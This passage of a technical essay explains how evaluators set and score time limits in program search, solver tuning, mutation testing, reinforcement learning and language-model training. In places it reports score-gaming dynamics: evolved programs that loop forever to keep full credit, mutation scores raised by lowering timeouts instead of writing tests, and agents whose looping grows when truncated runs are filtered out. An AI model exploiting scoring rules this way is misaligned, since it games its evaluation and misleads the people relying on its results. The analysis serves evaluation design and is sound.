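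The proof uses the fact that a program that stops at step t also describes t, because adding the instruction "run this and count the steps" gives a program that outputs t and is only c bits longer. Beyond the threshold, t has more than twice as many binary digits as the program has bits, so the program is too short to describe a typical t. It could still stop at a step such as 2^1000, which is easy to describe, but such numbers are rare. Calude and Stay conclude that the density of possible stopping times, which is their share of all steps up to time T, shrinks towards zero as T grows.

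A low density of stopping times doesn't make a particular program unlikely to stop. There are only 2^N N-bit programs, and each stops at most once, so at most 2^N of the first T steps can be stopping times. Their share is at most 2^N / T, which becomes tiny for large T even if every program eventually stops.

Calude and Stay also give probabilities, but these describe a stopping time chosen at random from an assumed distribution, not how programs behave. With one of the distributions in the paper, the probability that a program will still stop falls below 2^(−k) after k steps plus a constant. If that applied to actual programs, one that had run for 20 steps plus the constant would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of ever finishing, yet nearly every useful program runs longer than that and finishes.

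Calude and Stay acknowledge that the threshold also depends on the choice of machine. They describe a machine rigged so that a one-bit program tests the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, which makes the threshold for that program very small. On a machine that isn't rigged, the threshold is far too large to reach in practice. For a 100-bit program and c = 2, it is 2^205, or about 5 × 10^61 steps. They also cite a 3,484-bit program that stops only if it finds an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The threshold for that program has 2,100 digits.

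Experiments with tiny programs show that most of those that stop do so early. *Computer Runtimes and the Length of Proofs* (Zenil, 2012) reports running times for all 7,529,536 Turing machines with three states and two symbols. A Turing machine is a minimal computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time, and its current state and the symbol it reads determine what it does next. About 2.1 million of the machines halted, half of them at the first step and 98% within five steps. The counts end at step 14, but the slowest halting machine of this size is known to take 21 steps, so a few late ones seem to be missing.

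Zenil suggested using such distributions to set timeouts for theorem provers, with the wait chosen to be long enough to prove a desired share of the provable statements. This is good advice for an evaluator as long as the distribution comes from its own candidates. Half of Zenil's halting machines stopped on their first instruction, and a search that builds on working programs will produce few programs like that.

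### An exact cutoff for very small programs

For machines this small, mathematicians can work out the longest finite run. The Busy Beaver value S(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state, two-symbol Turing machine takes before halting when it starts on a tape of zeros. A machine still running after S(n) steps will never halt, so a budget of S(n) steps stops every endless run without cutting off any run that would have halted.

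*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that S(5) is 47,176,870, and Rocq has checked the proof. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found a machine that halts after exactly this many steps, but nobody could rule out one that runs longer before halting. The proof determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. General methods handled all but 13, which needed individual proofs. One of these 13 behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps before it enters a loop, so nobody could have shown that it never halts by running it until it repeated.

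An ordinary computer can simulate the 47 million steps of S(5) in about a second. With six states, the cutoff is useless because S(6) is greater than 2↑↑↑5, a tower of powers of two (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. One 25-state machine halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so proving the value of S(25) would require settling the conjecture. No method can compute S(n) for every n, because such a method would solve the halting problem. The known values also apply only to machines that start on a blank tape. A five-state machine that starts with other symbols on its tape may run for more than S(5) steps and still halt.

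### Giving up and starting again

If a program makes random choices, the evaluator can stop a run and start another that may finish sooner. *Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe* (Ashur and Har-Peled, 2025) gives the example of a program that finishes after one second with probability 1/100 and otherwise runs forever. Without a limit, the first run will most likely never end. If the evaluator stops each run after one second and starts again, it gets a result after an average of 100 runs, or 100 seconds.

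If X is the running time of a single run and t is the limit, the expected total time is

E[X | X ≤ t] + t × P(X > t) / P(X ≤ t).

The first term is the length of the successful run, and the second is the time lost on failed ones. When the distribution of X is known, the best schedule uses the same t for every run, chosen to minimize this expression. There is no reason to change t after a failure, because the next run is independent of the last and the situation is the same as at the start.

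Usually nobody knows the distribution of running times. Doubling the limit after each failure doesn't require knowing it, but works very badly here because a run that has not finished after one second never will. There is a slightly more than even chance that the first 68 runs all fail, and by then the evaluator has spent about 2^68 seconds, or nine trillion years.

Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman found a much better schedule in 1993. Its limits are

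1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

Each extension of the schedule repeats everything so far and then adds the next power of two. Long limits are rare enough that each length gets about the same total time. If the best schedule for a known distribution of running times takes L seconds on average, this one takes at most a constant times L log L, and no schedule chosen without knowing the distribution can improve on that by more than a constant factor. In the example, this schedule takes about 315 seconds on average.

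The logarithmic factor can add substantial running time. A program that always needs 1,000 seconds takes 11,240 seconds under the schedule, because it can't finish until the limit reaches 1,024 seconds. *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (2023) gives fixed running times as a case where the original program is faster without the schedule.

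Ashur and Har-Peled offer some alternatives with similar guarantees. The simplest is to draw each limit at random, with the probability of t seconds proportional to 1/t². This does well with high probability, but the expected limit is infinite, so an unlucky draw can let a run continue for a very long time. They also suggest suspending a run at its limit and resuming it when the schedule next reaches a longer limit, which avoids repeating work. Suspended runs take up memory, so an evaluator can keep only a limited number.

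The gain from restarting may be modest in practice. For ProbSAT, a randomized solver for logical formulas, *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (2019) reports an average speedup of 1.393 with the best restart times, estimated from the measured runs. Restarting a deterministic candidate doesn't help, because it would repeat the same run. But most program searches make random choices when they generate candidates, so restarting the whole search can help if it is stuck with a poor set of parent programs.

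### Raising the limit for promising candidates

An evaluator can also start every candidate on a low limit and raise it only where that seems worthwhile. Researchers have worked out guarantees for this approach in algorithm configuration, where the candidates are settings of one program, such as a solver, and the goal is the lowest average running time on a set of problems.

*Efficiency Through Procrastination* (Kleinberg, Leyton-Brown and Lucier, 2017) introduced Structured Procrastination, a method that starts with very short time limits. When a run times out, the method doubles that run's limit and moves it to the back of a queue, where it waits until easier runs are done. With high probability, the method finds a nearly optimal setting, and its worst-case running time is nearly the lowest possible for any method.

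A definition of "nearly optimal" has to allow for some timeouts. A setting might take a thousand years on one problem in a million, which would ruin its average, and no practical number of runs would reveal this. A setting is therefore called (ε, δ)-optimal if there is a time limit θ such that at most a fraction δ of the problems take longer than θ, and the average time, counting those runs as θ, is at most 1 + ε times the best setting's average.

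Showing that a setting takes more than 1 + ε times as long as the best one, even when a fraction δ of its runs may time out, takes roughly 1/(ε²δ) times the best setting's average running time. That multiple is 10,000 for a setting that is more than 10% too slow when 1% of its runs may time out, and 10 for a setting that takes more than twice as long as the best when 10% may time out. A search can therefore reject clearly bad settings quickly, and should spend most of its time telling the good ones apart.

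The original method, Structured Procrastination, didn't take advantage of this. In *Procrastinating with Confidence*, Kleinberg, Lucier and colleagues (2019) give an example with two settings, one that always takes 100 milliseconds and one that always takes 1,000. Structured Procrastination runs each setting 7,500 times with a limit of 1 millisecond, then 2, then 4 and so on, and produces no useful information for more than half an hour. Their improved version takes less than two minutes to reach a limit of 128 milliseconds, which is long enough for the faster setting to finish. It keeps a cautious lower estimate of each setting's average time and always runs the setting with the lowest estimate next. A slow setting's estimate soon rises above that of a fast one, and the slow setting then gets no more time.

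In a test on recorded running times for 972 settings of the MiniSat solver, the new version had found a setting among the best 1% after about 10 days of processor time. The rival method in *LeapsAndBounds* (2018) has a better worst-case guarantee, but it took at least 100 days in every trial. Its user also has to fix ε and δ in advance, without knowing how long the search will take. The new version can stop at any time and return the best setting found so far.

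For years, people who configured real solvers mostly used methods without guarantees, such as SMAC, because they were faster, but that advantage may be gone. In *Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration*, Graham, Rojas Velez and Leyton-Brown (2025) improved a method named COUP. It starts with a time limit, one second in their experiments, and doubles it if it proves too low. With four solvers and 20 collections of problems, COUP performed about as well as SMAC and kept its guarantees. The user specifies how much a result is worth after a given time, so COUP can also handle a hard deadline or a price per hour of computing.

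These guarantees don't apply directly to a program search. They assume that candidates differ only in speed, while a program search also has to judge how good the answers are, and it generates new candidates from those that have done well so far. But starting with a short test works there too. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for rules that decide which stored data a language model should discard to save memory. Each candidate first takes a short test, and only those that pass get the full evaluation. By the paper's estimate, this used about an eighth of the computing needed to evaluate every candidate fully. However, the search loses any candidate that does poorly on the short test but would have done well in the full evaluation.

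### When more time helps

Complexity theory has two theorems about larger budgets that seem to contradict each other. The time hierarchy theorem, which goes back to Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns in the 1960s, implies that a sufficiently larger budget always makes new problems solvable. For example, there is a yes-or-no problem that some program solves in about n³ steps on inputs of length n, but that no program solves in about n².

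The proof is the halting argument with a budget added. A program D takes another program's text as input, runs that program on its own text for n^2.5 steps, and returns the opposite answer if it finishes. D always stops, and n³ steps are enough for it, including the overhead of interpreting and counting. Suppose some program solved the same problem in about n² steps. Given that program's text, padded with comments if it is too short, D would have time to finish the run and return the opposite answer, so the program would be wrong about its own text.

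The gap theorem, found by Boris Trakhtenbrot and later by Allan Borodin, shows that even an enormous increase in a budget can fail to make any new problem solvable. For any computable way of enlarging a budget, such as from t steps to 2^t, there is a computable budget t(n) for which this happens.

To construct t(n), number all programs and consider only the first n of them on inputs of length n. There are finitely many such runs. Start with a small t and check whether any of them stops after more than t steps but within 2^t. If one does, raise t past its running time and check again. Each increase takes t past at least one more running time, so eventually no run stops in that interval, and this t becomes t(n). Now take any program that always stops within 2^t(n) steps. Once n reaches the program's number, its running times cannot lie in the interval, so it stops within t(n) steps. A table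 can store the answers for the finitely many shorter inputs.

The gap theorem does not contradict the hierarchy theorem, because t(n) is so irregular that no program can compute it within t(n) steps. D has to compute its time limit to stop on time, so it could not use t(n) as its budget. The hierarchy theorem holds for the budgets people choose, such as a million steps or n², so the gap theorem is no argument against raising a real limit.

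Any fixed set of candidate programs has finitely many running times, often with wide gaps between them. If all the programs that ever stop need less than 3 seconds, raising the limit from 5 seconds to 60 lets no more of them finish. The evaluator can test for this by rerunning a random sample of timeouts with ten times the limit. If none of 300 finishes, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the timeouts would have finished within the longer limit. This holds only for the candidates the search is producing now, because it may start to produce slower ones under a higher limit.

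### Limits in published searches

In recent program searches, a language model usually writes the candidates. An early example is FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023. Its evaluator discarded programs that exceeded a time or memory limit. Google DeepMind followed it with AlphaEvolve in 2025, and OpenEvolve is an open-source implementation of the same approach.

*AgenticEvolve* (2026) compares a newer system with OpenEvolve and lists the time limits of both. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) mentions a limit from a later version of AlphaEvolve. *RadonBench* (2026), a set of geometry problems for testing search methods, gives candidates a budget of calls to a particular function.

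| Search | Limit for each candidate | Details |
|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | A time limit and a memory limit | The evaluator discarded programs that exceeded either |
| OpenEvolve 0.3.2 | 300 seconds | Default setting |
| *AgenticEvolve* | 60 seconds on one task, 150 on another | Looser outer limits of 90 and 180 seconds for OpenEvolve |
| AlphaEvolve-v2, according to *ThetaEvolve* | 1,000 seconds | Given as an example of a large timeout |
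| *RadonBench* | 1,000 calls to the function `find_rps` | Same random seed for every candidate |

The time limits are far higher than the one second that Sasanka and Krommydas allowed their randomly generated programs, probably mainly because each candidate takes much longer to produce. In *AgenticEvolve*, the language model needs about five minutes per request, and a run yields only 180 programs, which take about 15 hours to write if the requests run one after another. Even if every program used its full 150 seconds, evaluating them would take only half as long. It would make little sense to discard a program that took five minutes to write just to save a minute of evaluation. This changes at 1,000 seconds, and *ThetaEvolve* notes that evaluation often becomes the bottleneck, which is why AlphaEvolve evaluates many candidates in parallel.

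The budget in *RadonBench* is the same on every machine, but an endless loop that never calls `find_rps` would never use it up. The budget therefore needs to be combined with a time limit, as a solver's resource counter does.

When the candidates are themselves search programs, as they mostly are in the AlphaEvolve experiments of *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), they can use all the time they are allowed to look for better answers. A sorting program that finishes in a second, by contrast, gains nothing from a limit of 1,000 seconds.

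## Scoring a run that was cut off

Whatever limit an evaluator sets, some runs will reach it, and the evaluator has to decide how they affect a candidate's score. It can discard such a run, count it as a failure, treat it as if it had finished exactly at the limit or used a multiple of it, or give credit for the output so far. The search then breeds from the candidates with the best scores, so if the rule gives bad candidates high scores, the search will produce more like them.

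A run that is cut off at 100 seconds shows that the program needs more than 100 seconds, but not how much more. Statisticians call such a measurement right-censored. *A Survey of Methods for Automated Algorithm Configuration* (2022) describes the observation as the smaller of the running time and the limit, together with whether the run hit the limit. An evaluator should record both, because a log that contains only "100 seconds" doesn't distinguish an endless loop from a program that finished just in time.

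### Three candidates and a 100-second limit

Suppose an evaluator runs three candidates on ten cases each, with a limit of 100 seconds per case. Candidate A solves nine cases in 10 seconds each and times out on the tenth. B solves all ten in 30 seconds each. C solves the five easy cases in 2 seconds each and hangs on the other five.

| Rule for timeouts | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
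| Discard them | 10 s | 30 s | 2 s | C |
| Count them as failures and ignore speed | 9 solved | 10 solved | 5 solved | B |
| Charge the limit | 19 s | 30 s | 51 s | A |
| Charge twice the limit | 29 s | 30 s | 101 s | A |
| Charge ten times the limit | 109 s | 30 s | 501 s | B |

C wins only if the evaluator discards timeouts, because the hard cases, where it hangs, are then left out of its average. If somebody repaired C to solve each hard case in 90 seconds, its average would rise from 2 seconds to 46, and the search would reject the repaired version.

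The median has a similar flaw. If C solved one more case in 2 seconds, its median would be 2 seconds, whatever happened on the other four. *ParamILS* (2014), which describes a tool for tuning solver settings, reports that minimizing the median running time led to settings that timed out on a large minority of the problems.

### How large a penalty?

The last three rows of the table give the penalized average runtime (PAR). PAR-k is the average running time when each timeout counts as k times the limit, so the last row is PAR-10 (often written PAR10). The choice of k can decide the winner, because PAR-k equals PAR-1 plus (k − 1) times the limit times the share of runs that timed out. For A this is 19 + 10 × (k − 1), which exceeds B's 30 seconds when k is above 2.1.

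Whatever the scoring rule, A is faster than B on average only if its unfinished case needs less than 210 seconds, and we can't tell from the data whether it does. B is certainly faster than C on average, because C's true average is at least 51 seconds.

Common practice varies. The 2021 SAT Competition, a contest for solvers of logical formulas, used a factor of 2, and so does *AutoSAT* (2024), which uses language models to improve such solvers. In AutoSAT's version, a solver that fails to return a result for any other reason gets the same penalty as one that times out. *Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (2026) reports factors of 1, 2 and 10 side by side for three methods on 240 problems, with a limit of 300 seconds:

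| Method | Solved | PAR-1 | PAR-2 | PAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CL | 213 | 54 s | 88 s | 358 s |
| TCT | 175 | 96 s | 178 s | 828 s |
| TOT | 89 | 196 s | 385 s | 1,895 s |

The order is the same in every column, and no larger factor could change it, because the methods rank in the same order by PAR-1 as by number of timeouts. Publishing PAR-1, the limit and the number of timeouts lets readers calculate the score for any factor.

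Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden (2022), in *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions*, call the penalty factor arbitrary and also point out that a program's penalized score can improve when the limit goes up. If A's last case takes 150 seconds, its PAR-10 is 109 seconds with a limit of 100 and 24 seconds with a limit of 200. If the case never finishes, the higher limit gives 209 seconds. An evaluator that raises its limit during a search therefore has to rescore the old candidates before comparing them with new ones.

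They suggest starting, as COUP does, from how much an answer is worth after a given time. From six assumptions about reasonable preferences, they prove that choosing between programs amounts to comparing their average values, where a run's value is highest for an immediate answer, never rises with time, and is zero at the time limit. Every run that times out is therefore worth zero, whether the program would have needed a thousand years or a trillion. That seems right, since nobody would have waited for either.

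PAR-k fits this scheme if an answer after t seconds is worth 1 − t / (k × limit). An answer right at the limit is worth nothing under PAR-1, half as much as an immediate one under PAR-2, and 90% as much under PAR-10. This makes k easier to choose. PAR-10 is sensible if solving the cases matters more than speed, and PAR-1 fits better if an answer just before the limit is nearly useless.

### Estimating how long the run would have taken

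Sometimes an evaluator needs to predict the running time itself, for example to choose the best solver for each new problem. *Machine Learning for Online Algorithm Selection under Censored Feedback* (2021) notes that an evaluator who leaves out the stopped runs, or records them at the time limit, will systematically underestimate running times.

*Run2Survive* (2020) instead uses survival analysis, a set of methods that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. These methods fit a distribution of running times by calculating how probable the observations would be under it. A run that finished after t seconds contributes the probability density at t. A run that stopped at the limit is known only to need more time, so it contributes the probability of taking longer than the limit.

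The simplest such model assumes that a running program is equally likely to finish in any given second, however long it has been running. The best estimate of the average run time is then the total time spent divided by the number of runs that finished. For C, that is 510 / 5 = 102 seconds, compared with 2 if the evaluator discards the timeouts and 51 if it records them at the limit. The model is wrong for C, whose runs take either 2 seconds or more than 100. Even with a model that fit the data better, estimates for times beyond the limit would still come from the model's assumptions. If C's five stopped runs are endless loops, C has no finite average to estimate.

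### Credit for partial output

When a call runs out of gas, Ethereum undoes everything the contract did. An evaluator can instead score what a candidate produced before it was stopped. This suits an anytime program, which keeps improving its answer until something stops it, and the evaluator should score the last complete answer. For other programs, partial credit can guide a search toward better candidates, but it can also reward endless loops.

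*AI Programmer* (Becker and Gottschlich, 2017) describes a genetic algorithm that writes programs in a language with only eight instructions. To evolve a program that prints "Hello World", it awards up to 256 points for each of the 11 characters, depending on how close the printed character is to the right one. When a program reaches the perfect score of 2,816, the search stops and returns it. The interpreter ends any program that exceeds a maximum number of instructions, and the evaluator can then deduct a penalty from its score.

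Without that penalty, a program that printed "Hello World" and then looped forever would earn the full 2,816 points, and the search would return it as the solution. Any deduction prevents this, but its size affects how programs rank. With a penalty of 256 points, a program that prints the perfect output and then loops forever scores the same as one that prints ten correct characters and stops. Either could be the better parent, depending on whether it is easier to fix the loop or the missing character. Becker and Gottschlich found that endless loops often arose in early generations, because the search was maximizing the score at the expense of running time.

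### Timeouts in mutation testing

In mutation testing, which measures how good a set of tests is, a timeout usually improves the score. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate change, and runs the tests on every mutant. A test that fails on a mutant "kills" it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

Some changes create endless loops, for instance by turning `i = i - 1` into `i = i + 1` in a loop that ends when `i` reaches zero. *Mutation Testing Optimisations using the Clang Front-end* (2022) counts a mutant that times out as killed. PIT, a widely used tool for Java, does the same, according to *Characterizing High-Quality Test Methods* (2022). This makes sense because the original program passed the same tests in time, so a mutant that hangs behaves differently, and a developer who made that change by mistake would notice.

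A mutant may time out only because it is slow or the machine is busy, so *Measuring Coverage of Prolog Programs Using Mutation Testing* (2018) labels timeouts separately from killed mutants. Suppose that out of 100 mutants, 60 fail a test, 20 time out and 20 pass everything. The score is 80% if timeouts count as killed, 75% if the tool leaves them out, and 60% if they count as survivors. Under the usual rule, which counts timeouts as killed, lowering the time limit can only raise the score, so a team could improve its score without writing any tests.

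The case for leaving timeouts out of the score is stronger when the tool runs a verifier instead of tests. *MutDafny* (2025) changes Dafny programs to see whether their specifications are strict enough for the verifier to detect the changes. If the verifier runs out of time, it has neither proved the changed program correct nor found anything wrong with it. *MutDafny* treats this result as inconclusive and excludes it from the score.

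### Time limits in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions, receives rewards and learns which actions lead to more reward. Many methods learn a value for each situation, which is the total future reward the agent can expect from there, with later rewards counting for less. After each step, the method moves its estimate for the old situation towards

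reward + γ × (estimated value of the new situation),

where γ is a number slightly below 1. If the episode has really ended, because a simulated robot has fallen over, say, there is no future reward and the second term is zero.

Training systems also end episodes after a fixed number of steps, so that the agent sees a variety of situations. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) showed that treating this cutoff as a real ending distorts the agent's value estimates. For example, a robot might earn 1 point per step for staying upright and be able to do so forever. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, its situation is worth 100 points. At most steps, the update leaves a correct estimate unchanged, since 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. At the cutoff, the software drops the second term and moves the estimate towards 1, although the robot is standing just as well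 as before. The learned value ends up between 1 and 100, depending on how often the agent reaches the limit.

The remedy is to keep the second term when an episode ends only because it reached the time limit. Pardo and colleagues tested this on a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop. After training on episodes of just 200 time steps, it could hop for at least a million time steps, or about two hours.

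This correction is right only when the limit exists for convenience in training. If the task itself ends after a fixed time, the cutoff is a real ending, and the agent's input must include the time left. When the task was set up this way, the same robot learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, because the extra distance counted and falling no longer reduced its reward.

The interface of *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast routines for this kind of learning, now distinguishes a true ending, which has a future value of zero, from a cutoff, which uses a value that the caller supplies. The problem remains when people learn from recorded data. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) evaluates robots from recordings in which some attempts ran out of time. By default, its method gives the situations in those attempts the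 worst possible value, but it corrects this if they lead to a situation that also occurred in a successful attempt. The correction matters most for robots that often recover from mistakes, because they might have succeeded with more time.

An evaluator of programs faces the same choice. If the winning program must answer within 50 milliseconds in use, a late answer should count as a failure. If the limit only saves computing time during the search, a timeout is missing information.

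### Truncated answers from language models

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and evaluators set a maximum number of tokens per answer. An answer that reaches the maximum is cut off, usually before it gets to a conclusion.

Some benchmarks discard answers that were cut off. *LatentMD* (2026), which tests for errors in the formatting marks that models put around text, does so with a limit of 7,168 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 12–13% of its answers this way, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 lost none. Gemini's answers were two to three times as long, and some repeated a single character in a loop. If a model loses 12.5% of its answers and makes errors in 10% of the rest, its error rate over all the questions could be anything from 8.75% to 21.25%. That range may be too wide to rank it against a model that lost nothing.

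The way a cut-off run is scored matters more in training, because the score changes how the model behaves afterward. In the usual method for mathematics and programming, the model writes several answers to each question and a program checks them. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. A truncated answer normally fails the check, so training discourages all the reasoning in it, even if the model was one line away from the correct result.

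*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, tried two alternatives. The first, overlong filtering, leaves truncated answers out of the update. The second adds a length penalty to the checker's score, which is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for any other. The penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens, then falls steadily to −1 at the maximum of 20,480. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore scores 0.5. A correct answer that finishes just before the maximum scores about 0, which is still better than a short wrong answer.

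The tests used problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and added the changes one after another:

| Training method | Score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 30% |
| With overlong filtering | 36% |
| With a change that keeps answers varied | 38% |
| With the graded length penalty | 41% |
| With a change in how long answers are weighted | 42% |
| With a rule that skips questions the model always or never solves | 50% |

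The two rules for long answers account for 9 of the 20 points gained. Because each change was added on top of the earlier ones, the figures do not show how well the graded penalty would work without filtering, or which of the two is better.

Filtering discards timed-out runs, so it should protect endless loops from a penalty, as discarding did for candidate C. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports this problem with agents that repair software. In the longest runs, the agent often kept repeating itself. Discarding those runs removed examples of what not to do, so looping could become more frequent. The paper instead used a graded penalty on the number of steps.

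In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid penalizing useful long answers while still penalizing repetitive ones. Their method leaves a truncated answer out of the update, with a certain probability, only if it isn't already wrong and its last 128 tokens differ from the 128 before them. Leaving out every truncated answer made performance rise quickly and then drop, while the selective rule was more stable and led to higher final performance. A small model trained with their full method scored 23.3% on a set of programming problems, compared with 20.4% for a version of DAPO. They also changed other settings, so the difference can't be attributed to the selective rule alone. The repetition test would also miss a model that repeats the same 200 tokens.

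Filtering can fail even without loops. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of his own training runs, describes a case in which most answers were long for good reasons and reached the maximum length. Filtering removed so many that the few left for each question tended to have the same score, and with no differences to learn from, the model stopped improving. The usual training statistics didn't show why. Verma fixed the problem by raising the maximum, and he advises always knowing what share of the data such a setting removes. These are one person's runs, not a controlled comparison, but the mechanism is convincing.

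Raising the token limit doesn't always reduce truncation. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) tested a small reasoning model with limits of about 32,000 and 64,000 tokens and found similar shares of truncated answers. Most answers that exceeded the lower limit also exceeded the higher one.

Counting truncated answers as failures remains common, and it pushes models towards shorter answers. In *PAEC* (2026), about a tenth of the answers exceeded the 3,072-token limit at the start of training, and the share fell as the model adapted. *PAEC* concedes that a higher limit might have helped models that depend on long reasoning. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) uses the rule deliberately to encourage short answers, giving 1 point to an answer that is both correct and within the limit and 0 to any other. The limit is part of the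 task in that case, as it is in the robot's final leap.

How much harm is done by scoring stopped attempts as failures depends on how many of them would have been right. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites a method named ESPO that stops unpromising attempts early and scores them as failures. ESPO's reported rate of stopping attempts that would have succeeded is 2.7%, low enough that few designers would object. The survey also describes how Kimi k1.5 generates long answers in segments and continues unfinished ones later, so an answer doesn't have to be scored when it reaches the end of a segment.

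The share of answers that reach the maximum length and the share that are highly repetitive can help in choosing between these rules. *Demystifying OPD* (2026), a study of models that learn from a stronger model's feedback, tracks both. It detects repetition with an ordinary compression program, which shrinks repetitive text far more than normal text. This method also catches longer loops that a 128-token comparison misses. If most truncated answers are repetitive, they should count as failures. If few are, the limit is probably too low.

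## Checking whether the best candidates sit at the limit

The rule for timeouts also affects candidates that finish. If a program's answer keeps improving as it runs, and the evaluator doesn't penalize running time below the limit, the best-scoring version will use nearly all the time allowed. If running for 1.9 seconds scores better than running for 1, most of the candidates that survive a search will eventually run for about 1.9.

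A cluster of the best candidates just below the limit may be harmless, but it may also mean that the winning program will fail on a machine slightly slower than the evaluator's.

### How close to the limit is best?

Suppose that a candidate with a planned running time of t milliseconds scores log₂(t) points, so that doubling the time adds one point. The limit is 2,000 milliseconds, and a run that exceeds it scores zero. Actual running times vary around the plan according to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. The expected score is then

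log₂(t) × Φ((2000 − t) / 20),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, so the second factor is the chance of finishing in time.

The best plan is to work for about 1,933 milliseconds. At that point, another millisecond of work adds about 0.00075 points, but the added risk of losing all 10.9 points lowers the expected score by the same amount. The table compares this plan with others, first on the original machine and then on one that takes 5% longer to do the same work.

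| Planned time | Timeouts | Expected score | Timeouts, slower machine | Expected score, slower machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ms | 0% | 9.97 | 0% | 9.97 |
| 1,800 ms | 0% | 10.81 | 0% | 10.81 |
| 1,933 ms | 0.04% | 10.91 | 93% | 0.75 |
| 1,960 ms | 2.3% | 10.69 | 99.8% | 0.02 |
| 2,000 ms | 50% | 5.48 | 100% | 0.00 |

The best plan scores only a tenth of a point higher than the 1,800-millisecond plan, but a search that ranks candidates by score will still select it. On the slower machine, the best plan loses nearly all of its score.

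These figures are for programs that do a fixed amount of work, such as a set number of loop passes. A program that reads the clock and stops after 1,933 milliseconds does about 5% less work on the slower machine and loses only 0.07 points. The two programs run for the same time on the evaluator's machine, so they look the same in a histogram of running times.

A deterministic meter has no noise, so the best plan is to run right up to the limit. This is safe until somebody changes the limit or what counts as a step.

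Many evaluators run each candidate on a set of cases and score it zero if any of them times out. With 100 cases, the 1,933-millisecond plan would score zero about 4% of the time. The best plan under this rule is still close to the limit, at about 1,909 milliseconds.

The winners end up closer to the limit than the model's optimum because of luck. A plan of 1,960 milliseconds gets through 50 cases without a timeout about 32% of the time, and when it does, it scores higher than the 1,933-millisecond plan. If a search tests dozens of such candidates once each, some will pass and rank at the top. Only about 1% of such candidates would get through 200 cases. An evaluator should therefore retest the finalists on fresh cases before choosing a winner.

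### Programs that search until time runs out

Some programming contests reward this use of time. In the AtCoder Heuristic Contests, contestants write programs for problems whose best solutions nobody can compute, and the programs compete on the quality of their answers. In one problem, the program must choose 50 of 1,000 delivery orders and plan a short route for a courier to deliver them. It has 2 seconds per case, and if it fails on any of the 100 cases, the whole submission scores zero.

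*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) turned 40 of these problems into a test for language models, with limits of 2 to 10 seconds per case. In one experiment, each model had up to four hours per problem to write a program, see its results on 50 public cases and improve it. The instructions stated the time limit. Of the programs that passed all the public cases, the one with the best public score was then tested on the hidden cases.

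Some of the programs that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote ran close to the time limit, such as 1.98 seconds out of 2. They passed most hidden cases, but small variations in running time caused a few timeouts, so the submissions scored zero. Imajuku and colleagues attribute the model's worst results to these timeouts. On a scale where it averaged 1,352, it got 123 on one problem and −70 on another. OpenAI's o4-mini-high scored above 2,200 on both.

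A margin of 20 milliseconds can be reasonable. If the standard deviation were 5 milliseconds instead of 20, the best planned time for a single case under the model above would be 1,981 milliseconds. But delays on a real computer don't follow a normal distribution. Most are tiny and a few are large, so a margin that looks safe after 50 cases may fail after several hundred. AtCoder generally discourages submissions that run this close to the limit for this reason.

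The best programs in this experiment mostly used simulated annealing, a method that can fill any amount of time. It makes random changes to a solution and keeps the improvements. To escape dead ends, it also occasionally keeps a change for the worse, but does so less often as the run goes on. All six problems on which o4-mini-high scored at least 2,000 suited this method.

Imajuku and colleagues also reran some solutions from older contests on AtCoder's newer, slightly faster hardware, and the scores and rankings hardly changed. Slower hardware would have made the test informative, but on faster hardware one would expect this result from both kinds of program, since a program that does a fixed amount of work finishes earlier and one that reads the clock gets a little more done.

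AlphaEvolve uses candidates of this kind in what its developers call search mode. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, each candidate gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best mathematical construction it can, and it receives that construction's score. A single request to the language model can produce a program that checks millions of constructions, using little compute for each.

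Each candidate receives the best construction found so far and has to improve it. Early in a search, this may favour candidates that explore broadly, and later in the search it may favour those that make fine adjustments. A candidate's score therefore depends on when it ran, because better constructions are harder to improve. Rerunning a candidate with a different limit requires giving it the same starting construction.

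When AlphaEvolve searches for a construction, it hardly matters if every candidate runs right up to the time limit, because anyone can check the construction afterwards and nobody needs the program again. But in the system's other mode, the candidate must solve a problem for any size n. A program that barely finishes at the largest size tested will probably time out at the next one.

### Size limits in genetic programming

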